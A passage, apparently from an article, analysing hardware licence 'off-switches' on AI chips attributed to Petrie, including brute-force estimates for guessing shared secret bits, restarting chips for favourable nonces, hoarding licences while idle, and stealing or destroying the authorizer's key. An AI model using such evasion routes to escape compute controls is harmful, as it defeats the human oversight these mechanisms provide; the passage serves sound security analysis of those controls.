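One design uses no cryptography. The block and the authorizer share 10,000 secret bits, and each nonce selects 50 of them. With about 100 licences over five years, an attacker who recorded them all would know at most half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 for the next licence. That takes some 33 million tries, or about a year at one try per second.

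This estimate may be too optimistic. If the attacker can restart the chip to get a new nonce after each failed guess, some nonces will happen to select mostly bits he knows. His chance per try is 0.75⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million. At two seconds per try, he would succeed in about six weeks on average. He could work on many blocks at once, but he would need a new success for every licence period.

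Petrie hasn't reported building a chip with security blocks. Someone would also have to check the layout for calculations that bypass every block, and compare samples of the finished chips with the design in case a manufacturer had left a way around the blocks.

#### What an off-switch can't control

A licence limits how much a chip computes, regardless of what the computation does. If an AI agent runs on a licensed chip, the security blocks will let through its 101st payment request just as they did its first. An off-switch could stop the agent only by stopping the chip, along with everyone else's work on it.

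Refusing a licence also takes effect late. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop honest users. An owner who has just received one can therefore continue for days after the authorizer decides to refuse the next. Because the allowance falls only while the chip is computing, an owner might also keep a chip switched on but idle, collect licences, and use them all later, unless the design sets a maximum or the authorizer notices.

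The authorizer also becomes part of the trusted base. Anyone who steals its private key can license every chip that accepts the key, and anyone who destroys all copies of the key can permanently disable those chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to approve each use of the key, and giving different batches of chips different keys.
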